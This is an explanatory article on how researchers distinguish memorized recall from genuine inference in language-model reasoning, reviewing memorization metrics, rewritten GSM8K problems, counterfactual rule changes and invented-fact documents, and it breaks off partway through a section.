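# Telling memorized recall from inference in language-model reasoning, from common to rare inputs

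## What recall and inference are, and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write a reply, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of tokens, adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get a higher probability. This training rewards a correct prediction equally whether the network recalled a sentence that appeared a thousand times in the corpus or computed the answer from scratch. The difference matters to anyone relying on the model, because the same computation can also work on a problem that nobody has written down before.

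In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training task leaves traces in everything a model does later. They described a model answering a math question as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Their analysis left out the training that follows pretraining, which developers have since come to use much more. To make a reasoning model, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train a model to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each step is still a sequence of predicted tokens, so the question of whether the model is recalling or inferring arises at every step.

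Recall means producing a step because the same or closely similar text was frequent in training. Inference means producing it by a computation that also gives the right result on material absent from training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses the example of naming the capital of the state where Dallas is located. A model could output "Austin" because the training data contained that question and its answer, or because the model combines two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A model can also use a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. If the word "altogether" in a school problem nearly always goes with addition, a model can add whatever numbers it finds and be right most of the time, even on problems it hasn't seen.

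### The long tail

Some words, facts and types of problem occur far more often in text than others. A common idealization is Zipf's law, under which the i-th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items, the top one accounts for almost 9 percent of all occurrences, while the 10,000th appears less than once, on average, in 50,000 draws. The many inputs that each occur rarely are called the long tail.

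*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to think that models may recall rare items as well as common ones. In 50,000 draws from the distribution just described, about 17 percent are items that appear exactly once. Some of these belong to groups that will come up again and others are outliers, but one appearance is not enough to tell which. A learning algorithm that does not fit them therefore loses the useful ones too, and Feldman estimated that this adds about 7 percentage points of error in this setting. The argument concerns systems that label examples, and it assumes that a rare item's label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data, so it does not apply where a rule covers the rare case.

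*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also use memorized rare examples for inference, by combining them to answer new combinations. How rare a task can be before a model fails to learn it depends on the model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted tasks into a pretraining corpus at controlled frequencies and found that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. Solution methods can be rare too. In the reasoning traces that *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examined, many methods appeared only a few times, and training sets that covered more of the rare ones gave better results on general reasoning tasks.

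A distribution shift is a difference between test inputs and training inputs, such as a move from common to rare inputs. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can make a test appear to involve a distribution shift when there is none.

### Three senses of memorization

Researchers use "memorization" in at least three senses, and the same text can score high in one and near zero in another.

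*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a test for verbatim reproduction. A string s is extractable if the training data contain some prefix p followed by s, and the model, given p and always choosing the most probable next token, produces s exactly. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. But some text is easy to guess. GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus, completed about 6 percent of the test strings, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on those strings.

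The shorter a string is, the more easily a model can reproduce it without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked the next ten tokens. It reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24 percent as often as passages from inside, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability.

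Counterfactual memorization asks how performance on an example changes when the example is left out of training:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, estimated this by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. They needed that many because randomness in a single training run obscures the effect of a single document. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), because removing one copy of a much-repeated text leaves the others in the corpus. Carlini and colleagues found that verbatim reproduction, by contrast, rises steadily with repetition.

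The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, showed this in a single experimental setup with strings from an artificial language. When they judged memorization by a fixed threshold for reproducing a string, the model memorized the most frequent of three strings first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The counterfactual measure reversed that order. They explain why with a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker needs less memory because knowing the language already supplies much of the text. Similarly, a model that can count from 1 to 1000 may reproduce a training string perfectly without having stored it.

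Neither measure fits reasoning well. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) points out that models rarely reproduce long passages when they reason, and retraining a large model without each example takes too much compute. The paper proposes a third sense, distributional memorization, which is based on counts in the corpus. Failing the verbatim test is not evidence of inference, because recall includes more than verbatim reproduction. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it, and a model can also reproduce the usual next step in a proof in new words.

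### Two adders and a mixture

There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Suppose one system stores the sums of 8,000 of them in a table and returns the sum of a neighboring pair when a pair is missing. Another system adds the units, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. Both systems give the same answers on the 8,000 stored pairs. If 36 + 59 is missing from the table, the second system still gives 95, but the first might give 94, the sum of 36 and 58.

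A tester who draws 50 pairs at random has a better than even chance of missing all 100 gaps, and would then report a perfect score for both. Drawing familiar sums makes this even more likely. An observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. For a stored pair that ratio is 1, so a thousand further correct answers on common sums would leave the odds unchanged. Accuracy on common inputs, however high, therefore cannot settle whether a model recalls or infers.

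A mixed system stores only the 100 sums of single digits and applies a carrying rule. For 36 + 59, it looks up 6 + 9 = 15, writes 5, carries 1, looks up 3 + 5 = 8 and adds the carry to get 9. It recalls the single-digit sums and infers the full answer from them. Deleting one entry from the big table causes an error in one sum, whereas deleting 6 + 9 from the small table causes errors in the 180 sums that have a 6 above a 9.

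The mixed system also needs far less training material. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, used that observation to explain how next-token training can yield inference. If each next token depends only on the last few tokens, a model only needs to see each short transition at least once, and can then join transitions into new chains of reasoning. In their artificial data, models trained on as little as one hundred-billionth of the possible chains learned to produce more than 95 percent of them. When the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, this advantage disappears and the model falls back on matching whole patterns. They regard step-by-step reasoning and pattern matching as ends of a spectrum. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had reached a similar view from tests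 of earlier models.

Real models seem to add with their own mix of methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found a collection of simple rules rather than a single algorithm or a full table, though *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites other work that does find algorithms. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path to estimate the size of a sum and another to compute the last digit exactly. But the explanation the model gives when asked how it got 95 describes carrying the 1, so a written explanation is poor evidence of the computation behind an answer.

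### Predictions

To separate the accounts, a researcher has to change something. The table gives the expected result for a pure case of each.

| Change | Recall | Inference | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased: new words, same problem | Accuracy falls as the wording moves away from the training text | Accuracy holds | Holds if the cue survives the rewording |
| Changed in meaning: similar words, different right answer | The old answer returns and is now wrong | The new answer is right | The old answer returns if the cue is still there |
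| Made rarer, at equal difficulty | Accuracy falls with frequency | Accuracy holds, if training taught the procedure well enough | Holds while the cue still goes with the answer |
| Removed from training, with its close copies | Accuracy on that item falls sharply | Little change, if other examples teach the procedure | Little change |

Paraphrase is probably the weakest of these tests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near token-exact retrieval that usually survives only small changes of wording, and paraphrasing detects that kind of memorization well. But a model that has stored the gist of a problem with its answer will still pass by recall. The mixed adder complicates the removal test because it still works after losing any one two-digit sum, but not after losing a digit fact.

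The more robust of two models can even be the one that relies less on its written steps. Nadgir and colleagues trained versions of a small model to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation, while another listed only the operations. Without interference, the first got 97 percent right and the second 59 percent, hardly better than a version that wrote no steps (56 percent). The researchers then inserted random operations into the written solutions, which a careful solver would have to undo, and the version that listed only operations did better than the one that tracked the equation. It was less disturbed because its answers depended only loosely on its steps. Even without interference, 16.6 percent of its correct answers followed incorrect working. For the version that tracked the equation, the share never exceeded 3 percent. The insertions changed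 the model's own steps rather than the problem, so the result does not contradict the table, but it does show that robustness in general is not proof of inference.

The rarity test has a weakness, because more examples both give a model more to recall and help it learn the procedure. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of related text in the corpus, and noted that either memorization or better generalization could explain the rise.

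### When accuracy drops

If accuracy falls when a researcher alters a problem or picks a rarer one, recall may have failed, or the change may have removed a surface cue that the model used as a shortcut. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) attributes much of the gap between benchmark scores and robustness to such cues, and treats contamination as a separate cause. A model that loses a cue may therefore become less accurate even if it never saw the original problem.

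The drop may also be sampling noise. A model that gets 80 percent right on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost 6 points, so a gap of 10 could be chance. Models also usually generate tokens by random sampling, so the same model can score differently on the same questions from one run to the next. Larger tests reduce the first source of noise, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the second.

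Rare inputs are often also harder, so a drop in accuracy on them does not necessarily show recall. This difficulty confound affects any comparison between common and rare material, and it is hard to remove. For example, large numbers are rarer in text than small ones and also take more steps to add. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that replacing the numbers in a problem tests memorization but also changes the mathematical constraints. It is also not always clear what equal difficulty would mean. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary addition with addition in other bases, and conceded that base 11 has one more digit to handle while sums in base 9 tend to be longer. They wrote that an objective measure of difficulty may not even exist.

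We can separate the effect of recall from that of difficulty by looking for results that difficulty alone would not produce. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for example, measured how closely nine models could complete well-known riddles from their opening words, then tested the models on those riddles and on altered versions where the stored answer no longer applied. Each standard deviation of closer completion multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the originals and by 0.76 on the altered versions. Greater difficulty could explain lower overall accuracy on the altered riddles, but it gives no obvious reason for a model to do worse on those whose originals it completed most closely.

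## Rewriting familiar problems with new names and numbers

A common way to alter a problem is to keep its structure and replace the names and numbers. New numbers usually change the answer, so recalling the original answer no longer works. Much of this research uses GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. Because GSM8K is so popular, there is a real risk that its problems appear in models' training data.

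### The template method

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. An invented question of the same kind is "Mara buys 4 trays of 12 seedlings and gives away 9. How many are left?" An annotator marks the name and the three numbers as changeable and gives each a range of values. The annotator also adds conditions that keep the question sensible. Mara cannot give away more seedlings than she bought, and if a question involves division, the answer usually has to be a whole number. The solution becomes a formula, x × y − z, that a program can use to compute the right answer for any new values.

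Automatic checks confirmed that the original numbers met the conditions and gave the original answer. The researchers also read ten variants of each template. After the tests, they reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

The researchers generated 50 variants of each question and arranged these 5,000 items into 50 test sets, each with one variant of every question. They tested 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Each prompt contained eight worked examples. The researchers always took the most probable next token, except with the o1 models, where this was not possible. For the other models, differences between test sets therefore came from the questions and not from random sampling.

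Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the variants, which the researchers took as a possible sign of contamination. Scores also differed between variant sets, with a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst sets for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, and most of the drop came from changing the numbers. The small effect of names is evidence against the simplest kind of recall, which depends on the exact wording. But a renamed question has the same answer, so a model can still answer it from memory, as it can with a paraphrase.

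The researchers also made questions harder by adding clauses. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. Harder versions add a further price cut after 25 minutes, and then a discount on bills over $10. In a separate test, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

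| Model | Originals | Variants | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

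*Percentage of questions answered correctly, from Mirzadeh and colleagues.*

GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the numbers in a problem changed, but it fell by more than 30 points when an irrelevant clause was added. Putting eight solved variants of the same question in the prompt made little difference for some models, although several weaker models improved a good deal. These errors seem to come from a shortcut rather than from recall of a particular question. Nearly every number in a school problem is used in the solution, and the researchers suspected that phrases similar to the added clause usually called for subtraction in the training data. A person used to such problems might also assume that an irrelevant detail, such as some kiwis being small, must matter, so the test partly measures how the solver interprets the question.

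Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile and perhaps closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. They hypothesized that the models try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data, and pointed out in support that accuracy fell faster and faster as they added clauses. This is weak evidence, because a solver that makes occasional mistakes also does worse on longer problems and, as they acknowledge, one clause can add more than one step.

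### Could the drops be chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed significantly from the score on the originals. For Google's Gemma2-9B, the variant scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, so their average had a standard error of only 0.4 points (3 divided by the square root of 50). Even a one-point difference would be significant under this test, and most models' drops were, with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as exceptions. But the test treats the score on the originals as exact, even though it comes from only 100 questions in one version each. In a 2025 critique, Ivanova and colleagues argued that the comparison should allow for uncertainty in both scores. When they did this, they found no significant drops.

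In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions and doubt that extensive testing would add much. They give the example of a student who can do grade-school mathematics but not high-school mathematics. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the student will score ten every time, rather than varying randomly around ten. Similarly, they argue, a model that understands a question should get every renamed version of it right. But Gemma2-9B failed some renamed versions of questions that it had answered correctly.

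This is a fair argument against calling the models reliable, but it does not show recall, because a system that computes its answers with occasional slips will also vary. Chance alone could also explain the spread. If a model had an independent 79 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores across 50 sets would differ by about 18 points. Gemma2-9B varied less than that. An advantage on the originals in particular would point to contamination, and a significance test is needed to check for one.

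### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the originals and variants again on 20 of the open models. Their main statistical concern was that 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a model cannot handle a percentage discount, it will probably fail most versions of a question that contains one. In the extreme case, where a model gets all versions of each question right or all wrong, 5,000 answers carry no more information about its ability than 100. Gemma-2-27b-it came fairly close, with uniform results on 56 of the 100 questions.

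They therefore used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each question its own baseline:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + u

Here V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is the random intercept, an offset for how easy the question is for that model in any version. The odds ratio, e to the power b, is the odds of success on a variant divided by the odds on the original, so a ratio of 0.5 means the odds halve. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by refitting the regression to 2,000 random resamples of the questions, keeping all versions of a question together.

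Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change at the usual 5 percent level, and all 8 changes were drops. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

The other models may also have had a real drop. If the variants were no harder than the originals, we would expect about one significant result in 20, but there were eight, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. Every model answered the same questions, so these 19 results are not independent, but they do suggest that the variants were somewhat harder for most models, for whatever reason. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7 points, with a 95 percent interval for its odds ratio from 0.21 to 1.07, which is compatible with either a large drop or none.

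One possible reason for the drops is larger numbers in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked at the number of digits in the answers and judged that the range had not grown significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the question texts and found a clear upward shift, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

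To control for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. For the seedling question, with 4, 12 and 9, the sum is 0.60 + 1.08 + 0.95, or about 2.64. A variant with 15 trays of 24 seedlings and 68 given away has a sum of 1.18 + 1.38 + 1.83 = 4.39. The steps are the same, but the arithmetic is 15 × 24 − 68 instead of 4 × 12 − 9. For Phi-2, each one-unit increase in this sum multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76, so the larger numbers alone would reduce its odds on this variant to about 0.62 times those on the original.

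| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
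| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

*The eight models with a significant drop, from Długosz and colleagues. Significance is at the 5 percent level, before correction for multiple tests.*

Four of the eight drops stayed significant, and again only Phi-2's remained so after the correction. Długosz and colleagues write that number size accounts for the significance of the other four. This is true, but number size accounts for much less of the drops themselves. For Phi-3.5-mini, the control removed about half of the effect on the log-odds. For Gemma-2B, it removed less than a fifth, just enough to make a borderline result non-significant.

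Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection about arithmetic. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found 98.9 percent correct on the original problems and 98.3 percent on the variants. This small difference grows over several steps. If a solution needs four correct equations, all four would be correct 95.7 percent of the time on the originals and 93.4 percent on the variants, a gap of 2.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a drop of 7.9 points for this model, and Długosz and colleagues measured 3.4, so arithmetic errors could account for a good part of the drop.

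Długosz and colleagues also tried other prompt formats. In one, the model writes a short Python program and an interpreter does the arithmetic. Phi-2, which had lost 20 points with the standard prompt, then scored 63.0 percent on the originals and 66.6 percent on the variants. Apparently, it could set up the new problems but had mostly been getting the arithmetic wrong. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did worse on the variants only with the standard prompt, and those drops did not depend on the size of the numbers. The researchers found no explanation for them other than patterns learned in training, though they could not rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

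Some of the figures that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported also look wrong. They list the same variant score, 25.6 percent, for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50 and 33 percent on the original questions. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7 and 22.8 percent on the variants, which reduces the base model's drop from 24 points to 0.3. They attribute differences from the earlier results mainly to model versions and prompt details, but identical scores for two different models look more like a copying error.

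The re-evaluation covers only models up to 27 billion parameters and leaves out the harder and irrelevant-clause variants, where accuracy fell most. Phi-3-mini scored 80.7 percent on the ordinary variants and 18.0 percent with an irrelevant clause, a gap too large to be explained by chance. But those variants are also the least informative about recall, because they add difficulty or a misleading cue.

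### Newer models

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* automates the template method and applies it to more recent models. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B converts each question into a formula, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer. The model then proposes new values and lists the phrases to replace, and the program makes the replacements and computes the new answer. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The new version changes this to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36.

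GPT-OSS answered 87.8 percent of the rewritten GSM8K questions correctly, a 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 80.6 percent, and Google's Gemma4 31B answered 74.2 percent. The reported drops were 12, 19 and 26 points. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter and more uniform problems, no model's score fell by as much as 4 points, and GPT-OSS answered all 570 MultiArith questions correctly.

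The GSM8K drops are probably too large. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly and measured every model's drop from 100 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 had solved only 83 percent of the original sample, so it would have failed some of these questions even if they hadn't been changed. Its real loss is probably between 2 and 19 points. Even GPT-OSS might fail an unchanged question on a second try. The GSM8K questions were also hard to rewrite. Only 39 percent passed all the checks, compared with more than 90 percent in the other two sets, and any faulty question that the checks missed would lower the models' scores. Some drop for GPT-OSS still seems likely, but the experiment cannot show whether it comes from reliance on recall, harder arithmetic, or less familiar phrases such as "a fifth as many".

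Evidence from computer code has similar problems. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took tests from 14 Python projects, hid the value that a piece of code should return, and asked seven models to predict it. A tool based on a language model then rewrote the tests with new inputs and ran the code to find the new correct values. With all the relevant source files in the prompt, every model did worse on the rewritten tests, by 3 to 9 percentage points. GPT-4.1-Mini fell from 66.6 to 58.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1 from 69.1 to 65.0 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded that all seven models rely partly on memorization.

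They describe the rewritten tests as logically identical to the originals, but they had their tool design "a more complex test case", including edge cases. In their example, the new input contains invalid attributes, which the model has to detect. The rewritten tests may therefore simply be harder.

Another result from the same paper also favors this explanation. When the models received files chosen by a search program instead of the right ones, the original tests' advantage over the rewritten tests mostly shrank. It fell from 7.8 points to 2.5 for GPT-4.1-Mini and from 4.1 to 1.3 for DeepSeek-R1, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on the rewritten tests. A model that has memorized the expected value does not need the source files, so recall should have given the original tests at least as large an advantage when files were missing.

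### Paraphrases and changes of meaning

A researcher can avoid the difficulty confound by counting how often a model still gives the original answer after the problem is changed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* with three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. They used 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages and selected those that a model had solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing a chain of thought. These cases give the most reason to suspect recall, because a model that answers immediately may have memorized the answer.

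They then edited each question in two ways. A paraphrase changed the wording and order but kept the numbers and the answer. A numerical edit changed one number so that the old answer would be wrong.

In English, the largest model solved 81 percent of the paraphrased questions without a chain of thought and 99 percent with one. After the numerical edits, it gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 32 percent of questions without a chain of thought and on 20 percent with one. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models remember some answers but mostly compute them.

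The true rate of recall is probably lower than these figures. About 10 percent of the edited questions still had the old answer as their correct answer, which could explain half of the 20 percent. With ten attempts, a model may also give the old answer by chance. The difference between the two conditions is more informative because it appeared for every model and language. Models gave the old answer less often when they wrote out their steps, so the chain of thought seems to contribute to the answer on these problems, at least by replacing a remembered or guessed answer with a computed one.

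A model can also recall a method instead of an answer. For example, a familiar exercise is to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 10. Rewriting the expression as (x − 3)² + 1 shows that the answer is 1. The same method works with other coefficients. But if x must be at least 5, the smallest value is 5, and a model that applies the usual method without checking the condition will still answer 1.

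*MATH-Perturb* (February 2025) tested for this by changing 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Simple changes kept the original solution method usable, while hard changes could make it unsuitable. All the models did worse on the hard changes. This could be because those problems were more difficult, but many of the errors came from applying a technique from the training data where it no longer worked. Adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt could make this worse. The study is too old to show how often current reasoning models make the same mistake.

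### What a drop means, and what no drop means

Models may do worse on rewritten problems because they can no longer recall a stored answer, but also because the numbers are larger, the phrases are less familiar or the question is less clear. To attribute the drop to recall, a researcher needs errors that point to it, such as the old answer or a method that no longer applies. By that standard, the paraphrase experiment and *MATH-Perturb* provide better evidence of recall than the larger and better-known drops in GSM-Symbolic, even though the paraphrase experiment also found that models compute most of their answers.

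If accuracy does not drop, the model probably did not depend on stored answers to those questions, provided that the test was precise enough, which it often isn't with only 100 originals. The model may still be recalling something more abstract. If it has seen hundreds of questions about trays and seedlings, it may have stored the pattern "multiply, then subtract" and only need to fill in the numbers. Applying the pattern to new numbers is inference, but this ability may not extend to problems with a different structure. Mirzadeh and colleagues have also published their templates, so developers can train models on any number of variants, which would make the variants as familiar as the originals.

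Changing only names and numbers therefore tests a model on a narrow range of unfamiliar material. To test a wider range, researchers can write entirely new questions, replace the real people and places in a document with invented ones, or change the rules of a task so that the usual procedure gives the wrong answer.

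## Changing the rules or the facts behind a problem

Changing the numbers in a word problem leaves the usual method intact. Researchers can also change something the method or the answer depends on, such as the base in an addition problem or the dates in a historical document. A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one of its usual rules changed. A model that relies on recall will tend to give the answer that was correct before the change.

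### Familiar tasks under new rules

Wu and colleagues developed this method in 2023. They describe a task as a function f_w(x) that gives the right output for an input x under a set of conditions w, which they call a "world". For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the base. The default world is the one that applies to most examples in text, such as base 10 for addition. A counterfactual task changes w, unlike template tests, which change x.

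To add 36 + 48 in base 10, we add 6 + 8 = 14, write 4, carry 1, and add 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 to get 84. In base 9, the columns count ones and nines, so fourteen is one nine and five ones. We write 5, carry 1, and get 85. The procedure is the same except for the point at which we carry, and a model that recalls the familiar sum will answer 84 in base 9 too. About a quarter of two-digit sums in base 9 involve no carry and have the same answer in both bases (e.g. 12 + 34 = 46), so only sums that carry in base 9 can distinguish recall from inference.

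A model could also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, so the correct answer for 48 is 50 rather than 49.

They tested four models of the time on 11 tasks. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when it wrote out its steps.

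| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
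| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |

*Percentage of correct answers by GPT-4, from Wu and colleagues. Guessing would give 50 percent on the chess task.*

GPT-4 failed more than 60 percent of the base-9 sums but only 10 percent of the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding explains at most a small part of the gap. Difficulty may explain more. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to convert numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the result back. To add 36 and 48 this way, a model has to convert them to 33 (3 × 9 + 6) and 44 (4 × 9 + 8), add these to get 77, and convert that to 85 (8 × 9 + 5). Each extra step is a chance to make a mistake. But a model only needs to convert if it adds much better in base 10. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has to find a melody's note in the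 usual key before transposing it may be relying too much on that key.

The differences between unusual bases are harder to explain by difficulty. GPT-4 scored 60.2 percent in base 8 and 74.0 percent in base 16, which programmers often use. It scored 38.6 percent in base 9 and 56.5 percent in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. Researchers have since compared common and rare versions of other tasks, such as ciphers, more directly.

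GPT-4's first scores also understate how much inference it can do. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent in base 9 and from 60.2 to 99.9 percent in base 8. Those examples cannot supply the answers to hundreds of other sums, so they must have helped the model apply a procedure.

Wu and colleagues concluded that reciting and reasoning lie on a continuum. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the changed version, which suggests that some of the skill transfers. They saw a sign of memorization in GPT-4's addition accuracy, which fell only from 98.2 to 83.4 percent in base 10 as the numbers grew from two digits to four, but from 38.6 to 14.6 percent in base 9. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of these additions have probably never appeared in any training corpus. A well-practiced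 procedure for base 10 seems a better explanation than stored answers.

### Newer models and altered programming languages

The simplest of these gaps closed quickly. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small test with several number bases. Harder tasks still produced large gaps. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, both trained by reinforcement learning, on problems whose rules contradict learned facts. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the smaller one's from 64.2 to 36.0 percent.

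*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on computer programs. The models received a program in a simplified version of the language C, along with a complete set of formal rules for running it, and had to predict the final values of the variables. In one condition, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In another, the researchers replaced the symbols with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings the models could learn only from the rules.

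Under the usual rules, the best accuracy was about 90 percent. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex, so the rule change does not account for the whole drop. Thimmaiah and colleagues concluded that the models often rely on learned associations with the symbols rather than on the rules they are given. Comparing exchanged symbols with new ones can test this more directly. Both require the model to look up what a symbol means, but only exchanged symbols have a competing meaning from training. If a model did much worse with exchanged symbols than with new ones, the main problem would be the conflict with what it had learned. If it did equally badly with both, it would seem to have trouble following unfamiliar rules in general.

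### Invented people, places and dates

Researchers can create a similar conflict by changing facts. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the people, places, organizations, dates and numbers. This gave 1,200 questions about the real introductions and 12,000 about the fictitious ones.

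The replacements followed rules that kept each document coherent. Events stayed in order, numbers that added up to a total still did, and new values stayed close to the real ones to avoid implausible results, such as a person living to 800. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented names did not exist. A language model drafted the questions and rules, and human annotators checked them, correcting almost half of the questions and answers.

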